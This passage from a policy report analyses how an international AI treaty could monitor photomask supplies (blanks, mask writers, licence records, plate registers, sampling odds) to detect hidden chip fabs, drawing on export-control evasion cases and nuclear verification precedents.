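The best-documented case of evasion concerns finished chips. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on any American list, ordered dies from TSMC, and in late 2024 analysts found a matching die inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. There is strong physical evidence that TSMC dies reached Huawei, but the figure of 2.9 million dies is SemiAnalysis' estimate, and no court has established who arranged the purchases.

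The case also shows the risk of relying on mask shops to recognise suspicious customers. TSMC makes most of its own masks, so its mask shop presumably handled every layer of that die. The layout should have been easy to recognise as an AI chip, yet the orders continued until somebody took apart a finished product. TSMC may have had no reason to object to an AI chip from an unlisted company. Inspectors would have to check who the customer really was, which a layout cannot show.

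Evidence for a network of Huawei-linked fabs is weaker. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) that Huawei was building chip factories under other companies' names. SIA said Huawei had bought at least two plants, was building at least three more, and was receiving about $30 billion in state support. If that was right, the plants could order American equipment that no supplier could legally send to Huawei. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added several companies that press reports had linked to the network to the Entity List, including SwaySure in Shenzhen and SiEn in Qingdao.

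The listings are public, but they do not prove the allegation. American officials need only reasonable grounds to list a company. Hamamoto likewise notes that an entry on Japan's list means exporters should check a buyer, and is not a finding of wrongdoing. The ownership links and the $30 billion remain claims by a trade group whose members compete with Huawei. Still, outsiders suspected these fabs while they were being built and had found names and locations without any inspections, which suggests that a large secret fab would be hard to hide completely.

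A third case depends on what counts as one fab. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that satellite images showed an enclosed bridge between two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, which would allow wafers to move between them automatically. American rules restricted sales to one building as an advanced fab and treated the other as a separate site with older technology, which suppliers could equip more freely. Satellite images do not show what the wafers were for, so the claim that SMIC used the bridge to make advanced chips with machines licensed for older ones is an inference. In December 2024 the Commerce Department told exporters to treat a physical connection to an advanced fab as a warning sign.

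The MATCH Act's sponsors worry that the named firms buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. To stop this, they want to control companies and their affiliates instead of individual plants. According to Tom's Hardware, officials currently have to judge each subsidiary separately, whereas the bill would cover new subsidiaries and joint ventures automatically. A US rule of September 2025 would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but the government suspended it within two months. None of these measures would catch a company that successfully hides its owner.

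Masks would be easier to pass between buildings than wafers, because a mask set fits in a van and has to move only once, while wafers flow continuously over a bridge. An unlisted company could also buy the mask blanks openly, because blanks for DUV need no licence.

### What licence records tell a government

Exporters applying for an individual licence normally tell officials what the goods are, how many the buyer wants, who will use them and for what purpose. Japan requires individual licences for controlled exports to China, and any electron-beam writer good enough for critical layers is above the control threshold. Japan's trade ministry should therefore have a useful record of nearly every advanced mask writer that NuFlare and JEOL have shipped to China. Strong Chinese demand for JEOL's single-beam writers also suggests that the ministry often approves such sales.

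Export licensing records are less reliable once the machine has arrived. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* explains that Japan's 2023 rules do not control re-exports. The ministry can ask a licensed exporter to report them, but reporting is voluntary. A resale inside China needs no Japanese approval.

Trade between allies leaves fewer official records. A bulk licence lets a Japanese company send many shipments to South Korea without separate approval for each. An EU general authorisation lets exporters send most listed goods to the United States, Japan and a few other close partners, but IMS would still need a more specific licence to ship a writer to Taiwan. Deliveries between EU countries generally need no licence, so a writer sent from Austria to the Dresden mask shop would leave only commercial records.

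Some records will also contain innocent mistakes. Hamamoto cites ministry data for 2024 in which 52 per cent of violations of Japan's export law came from misclassified goods. His company uses the figure to advertise its classification software, but misclassification is plausible when a licence depends on whether an error is 16 nanometres or 18. An unlicensed shipment is therefore weak evidence of a secret programme.

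The gaps are clearest if the base-case fab from the earlier calculations is located in China and prints with DUV.

| Supply for the hidden fab | Approximate quantity | Foreign licence record |
|---|---|---|
| DUV blanks of all grades | 550 a year | None |
| DUV pellicles | A few hundred a year | None |
| Ordinary mask resist | Small | None |
| Imported shaped-beam writers | 1 or 2 machines | One application per machine |
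| Writers bought from another Chinese shop | 1 or 2 machines | Only the original sale |
| Specially designed parts for the writers | A few a year | Probably an application for each order |
| Masks from a declared Chinese shop | 383 a year | None |

Once the fab had its mask writers, requests for parts would be its only regular contact with foreign licensing officials. The state could hide these among requests from declared mask shops that own the same model. Customs authorities record shipments that don't need a license, but they group goods by tariff code, and 550 plates a year would not stand out in those totals.

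A request for a multi-beam mask writer from an unknown Chinese buyer would attract attention even if Austria or Japan rejected it. But a state that expected a refusal would avoid asking, so a lack of requests would not show that it had no programme.

Export controls do not cover domestic sales, which leave no export licence record. Hoya or AGC could supply a hidden EUV fab in Japan with its 67 blanks a year without exporting them, so the export rules on EUV blanks, the strictest for any mask supply, would not apply. The same gap is opening more slowly in China, where domestic makers can already supply the hidden fab's ordinary blanks. A usable Chinese electron-beam writer, perhaps five to ten years away, would remove the need for the main purchase that foreign licensing officials can now see.

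## How would a treaty monitor mask supplies?

Export licences apply only to goods that cross a border, and DUV blanks usually need no licence even then. A treaty could require suppliers to report every sale, including domestic ones, to an international body that would check the reports. Researchers have proposed similar schemes for AI chips and chipmaking equipment, but most of the proposals include little about masks.

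### What researchers have proposed

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests three ways to detect an undeclared fab. Governments would search satellite images and other intelligence for signs of construction. Monitors would check the sales of companies that supply fabs for undeclared purchases. Inspectors could then demand to see a suspicious site, which is called a challenge inspection in arms control. The paper uses these measures to show that methods from nuclear treaties could work for AI chips, but does not recommend them.

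Al Ramiah and colleagues sort the goods to track into three tiers. Tier 1 has the main manufacturing and design tools, such as EUV scanners and inspection machines. Tier 2 has components and consumables, including EUV masks, blanks and pellicles. Tier 3 has chip-packaging equipment. Companies would declare their stocks and transfers, barcodes or radio tags would identify physical parts, and auditors would visit suppliers and fabs. A company that broke the rules could lose access to everything on the list. They base the scheme on an American conflict minerals law, which relies on documents and outside audits to trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold.

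Al Ramiah and colleagues' list includes no DUV blanks, immersion scanners or mask writers. They present it as a set of examples that regulators would keep updating, so the omission may not be deliberate. A hidden fab without EUV could buy its blanks, pellicles and mask writers without buying anything on the current list.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking the chip supply chain from raw materials to EUV machines, and think governments could set this up in one to three years. They doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. The same doubt applies to advanced DUV blanks, which are also used for many ordinary chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to watching for new fabs, but expect that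 controlling equipment and materials, or inspecting fabs, would take significant effort.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest searching customs data for unusual movements of hardware and materials. They add that a state could evade this by making chips at home or using older ones. A hidden DUV fab would let a state do both.

Other recent work focuses on chips that already exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that rely on security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and personnel. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and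 found that six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would restrict exports of fab equipment.

### A register of blanks and machines

None of these proposals works out a scheme for masks, but their parts could be combined into one. Its core would be a register of individual items, run by the treaty's inspection body. The register should cover EUV blanks, advanced DUV blanks, electron-beam mask writers, and the machines that coat and inspect advanced blanks. Cheap chromium blanks and DUV pellicles are too numerous and too easy to replace to be worth registering.

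Blank makers would identify each plate by the engraved number suggested earlier for checking rejects, and report its grade, buyer and delivery address. The buyer would separately report receiving it. The two companies are often in different countries, so a state hiding a delivery would have to falsify a record it did not control.

A cheat could copy a number onto a cheaper plate, so the register also needs a feature that is hard to forge. Makers of EUV blanks already record such a feature when they map the defects in each plate. Defects buried under the mirror remain after the mask shop etches its pattern, and nobody could reproduce them in the same places on another plate. DUV blanks have fewer lasting defects, so inspectors might have to rely on small flaws in the glass instead.

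End-user checks would test whether a buyer is what it claims to be. Under the Blue Lantern programme, US officials check arms exports before licensing them, before the goods leave and after they arrive. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme has uncovered violations of American arms-export law. A buyer of advanced blanks should own an electron-beam writer or have a contract with a shop that does. The monitor could check this in the register without a visit, and a front company would fail the check on its first order.

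The machine register would record the location and owner of each mask writer. Owners would report sales and moves, and inspectors would watch machines being scrapped, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests for chipmaking equipment. Compiling the first list would be the hard part. If the world has 400 shaped-beam writers and owners cannot account for 5 per cent of them, 20 machines are missing at the start, and the base-case hidden fab needs only one or two.

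Service logs would show whether a declared machine did undeclared work. Suppose a shop reports making 350 advanced masks in a year, but the counter on its mask writer shows 7,000 hours of use. At 10 hours a mask, the machine had time to write 700. Test plates and rejects might explain some of the extra 3,500 hours, but not all of them. Manufacturers' engineers could read the counter on their regular visits, and inspectors could read it on machines that manufacturers no longer service.

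### Following plates instead of totals

The hidden fab's orders were far too small to notice in sales totals. A register avoids this problem because inspectors ask the owner of a particular plate to show it to them, and the result doesn't depend on how many blanks the country bought that month. If the market doubled, inspectors would have to check twice as many plates to cover the same share, but each check would be just as conclusive.

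Unlike totals, records of individual plates would also let a monitor spot deliveries to companies without a mask writer and check whether the plates a shop rejected were among those it had received.

The register would miss plates that never entered it, such as blanks a state bought before the treaty and concealed, plates it secretly made at home, and old masks it stripped and recoated. Suppliers could reduce the first gap by handing over several years of past sales records, so that inspectors could ask what happened to those blanks. But by then, mask shops would have destroyed many old masks without keeping proof.

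### The chance of catching a diversion

Suppose the mask shops in one country receive 30,000 registered DUV blanks of advanced grades a year. That is a little under a third of the 97,000 that the world could have bought in 2024 at $10,000 each. The hidden fab's suppliers divert 230 of them, about the middle of the range of 155 to 310 estimated earlier. Inspectors pick 1 per cent of the numbers at random, which is 300 plates, and ask the owners to produce each one as a blank, a mask or a reject. If diverted plates can never be produced, the chance of picking at least one is

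1 − (1 − share checked)^(plates diverted) = 1 − 0.99²³⁰, or about 90 per cent.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives a formula that also puts the number of random checks needed here at about 300 for a 90 per cent chance of detection. The paper's own example, a search for misused AI chips, takes 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year because it assumes 2.5 billion chips. If inspectors had to check blanks of every grade, they would need about 6,000 checks for the same chance of detecting a diversion of 550 blanks among China's 1.44 million.

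The table shows how the chance of detection changes with the share of plates checked.

| Diverted plates | 0.5% checked | 1% checked | 2% checked | 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230, three DUV designs a year | 68% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 105, one DUV design for five years | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 67, EUV blanks for three designs a year | 29% | 49% | 74% | 97% |

A fab that kept one design would be harder to catch because it would make all its masks at the start, giving inspectors only one chance. Inspectors could check a larger share of EUV blanks. Samsung uses roughly 5,500 a year, so checking five per cent would mean inspecting only about 275 plates.

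Honest companies would also fail some checks, because workers break plates, type numbers wrongly and forget to record deliveries. No such register exists, so any estimate of the error rate is a guess, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on that rate.

| Honest plates with faulty records | Expected false mismatches in 300 checks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% |
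| 0.01% | 0.03 | 3% |

At a 1 per cent error rate, inspectors would find a mismatch almost every year in an honest country, so a single mismatch would be poor evidence of cheating. Even at 0.1 per cent, about five alarms in six would be false if a state diverted plates in 50 of 1,000 monitored country-years like this one. Inspectors would get about 46 alarms in the years with a diversion and about 246 in the honest years.

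A second step, in which owners try to find or explain missing plates, would remove most of these false alarms. If they could account for 19 of every 20 plates missing for innocent reasons, years without diversion would leave about 14 unexplained cases and the diversions would leave about 45. Three in four of the unexplained cases would then be real diversions.

The owner needs time to find a sampled plate, but a cheating state could use that time to bring the plate back from a hidden fab. The returned plate would carry a layer of the secret chip, which inspectors could recognise only by comparing it with the declared design. If mask shops refused to allow that comparison, inspectors would have to see the sampled plates within hours.

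States that have accepted the strongest nuclear inspection rules admit inspectors to declared sites on two hours' notice or less. A mask shop could still claim that a mask had just left for a customer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests a minimum holding time for chips to prevent the same excuse, and a few days would be enough for masks.

### When the records disagree

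If a plate stayed missing, inspectors would do the full plate count described earlier at the shop that last reported it. They would need to look for another site only after that count.

Nuclear inspectors have caught false explanations by comparing documents. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had bought some material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. A treaty monitor would similarly check a mask shop's explanation against its supplier's records.

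Gaining access to an undeclared site is harder. The IAEA's standard agreements allow special inspections, but the agency rarely requests them and in practice needs credible evidence of a violation first. Many states have since accepted Additional Protocols, which make it politically easier to inspect undeclared sites. A mask treaty would need similar powers, because a few missing plates would rarely prove a violation.

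Inspectors would probably also need outside help to know where to look. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. If an agency named a building, inspectors could check the register for any listed machine, part or plate that had gone to that address or its owner.

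### Which states would have to join

A supplier can report its sales without the consent of the buyer's government. Harack and colleagues call this kind of information gathering unilateral, as opposed to cooperative methods, in which a state helps show that it is complying. Counting plates inside a mask shop is cooperative, so it needs the consent of the country where the shop is.

| Place | Companies that matter | What they would disclose |
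|---|---|---|
| Japan | Hoya, AGC, Shin-Etsu, NuFlare, JEOL, Lasertec | Every advanced blank sold; location and servicing of writers and inspection machines |
| Austria | IMS | Location, parts and servicing of multi-beam writers |
| South Korea | S&S Tech, the blank factory that Fusion bought, Samsung, SK Hynix | Blanks sold; plates received, used and rejected |
| United States | Veeco, KLA, Photronics, Intel | Coating and inspection machines sold; plates received, used and rejected |
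| Taiwan | TSMC, Tekscend's subsidiary | Plates received, used and rejected |
| China | SMIC, independent mask shops, blank makers | Plates received, used and rejected; all advanced blanks and mask writers made in China |

Japan and Austria matter most at the start, because the leading suppliers are there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China and could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development. Japan's suppliers would give it a strong claim to a seat. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement if China objected to its membership. The IAEA set a precedent by inspecting nuclear sites in Taiwan, which is not a member.

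If China stayed out of the treaty, the suppliers' governments could still make sales conditional on inspections. A Chinese mask shop that refused to show a sampled plate would get no more blanks. This threat would work until China had a good substitute for Japanese 193-nanometre blanks. It may have enough of them to supply one hidden fab within a few years.

Companies would dislike disclosing their sales, because early orders for blanks could show rivals when a new process was coming. The inspection body could protect the records the same way as the neutral auditor proposed for mask shops, but it would become an attractive target for spies.

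### Could a state hide an advanced fab at all?

Monitoring mask supplies is worthwhile only if a hidden fab is possible, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that one could make frontier AI chips today. Scher and Thiergart say that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and international rules and whistleblower protections might be enough to detect it.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC already makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV scanners, so a state can make useful AI chips without the machines that are easiest to track. This weakens part of the argument by Koopmanschap and Barten, who point to a few companies that dominate chipmaking, including ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners. The state would still need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in large quantities.

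However, SMIC has not shown that a state can do this in secret. Its fabs are at known addresses, and outsiders suspected Huawei's alleged network of fabs before all of it was built. But outsiders would not know about a well-hidden fab.

The answer also depends on how many chips a violator would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Huawei's 910C performs about 800 trillion operations a second. If it averaged 30 per cent of that speed in training, about 540 processors could reach the limit in 90 days. They contain 1,080 dies. At 18 working dies a wafer, making them would take 60 wafers, while the hidden fab in the earlier example processes about 330 a day.

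A state that wanted only 540 processors would be unlikely to build a fab, because it could divert them from declared production. They would be 0.04 per cent of the 1.5 million that Huawei may make this year. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect diversion to be more likely than a hidden fab in such a case. As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, hidden data centres become impossible to find sooner than hidden fabs, because fabs are larger.

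A hidden fab makes more sense for a state that wants tens of thousands of chips a year and expects inspectors to track existing chips closely. It could be much smaller than a commercial fab, but it could not shrink in proportion to its output, because it would need at least one of each kind of machine and a full set of masks even to print 100 wafers a month.

Building a clandestine fab may become easier with time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, but only while a few companies dominate the supply chain. If production spreads, he expects tracking to become much harder and the change to be difficult to reverse. Mask production has already begun to spread, as China's new mask shops and Fusion's purchase of a Korean blank business show.

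### What masks add to counting scanners

A treaty could track lithography scanners instead of mask supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, and scanners are the obvious place to start. A fab that processed 10,000 wafers a month with 85 masks would make 850,000 wafer exposures a month. It would need about five scanners running at 6,000 wafers a day, the rate ASML quotes for its latest immersion models, and more if the scanners were older or often idle.

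| | Immersion scanners | Electron-beam mask writers | Advanced DUV blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fab's need | 2–3 for the critical layers | 1–2 | 155–310 a year |
| Comparison | About 90 bought by Chinese companies in 2024 | Perhaps 40 in China's independent mask shops | 30,000 a year, as assumed above |
| Share | 2–3% | 3–5% | 0.5–1% |
| Can inspectors check all of them? | Yes | Yes | Only a sample |
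| Ease of hiding a transfer | Very hard | Hard | Easy |

Lithography scanners are a better target for monitoring than mask blanks. A scanner fills a room, needs its manufacturer's engineers to install it, and cannot be brought back overnight for an inspection if it has been diverted. Inspectors could visit every scanner in a country but could only sample the blanks. A missing scanner would also be more alarming than a missing blank.

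Mask records would give inspectors a second chance to detect a hidden fab if the scanner count failed. Suppose a state hides its scanners before the first count, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of never finding them. If the mask checks have a 10 per cent chance of missing the fab and the two failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is 2 per cent. But a state that hides scanners in advance could also hide blanks or finished masks, and then the mask checks would add nothing. If half of cheating states did this, mask records would cut the average chance of missing a hidden fab from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

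Checking masks would be more useful for catching a declared fab that secretly printed an extra design on its registered scanners. Counting scanners would not reveal this, because every machine would be in its place. Scanners normally read a barcode on each mask before loading it, so inspectors could compare a scanner's log with the register and look for masks that belong to no declared chip. This check would miss a fab that printed more wafers of an approved design. To detect that, inspectors would have to count the wafers or the finished chips.
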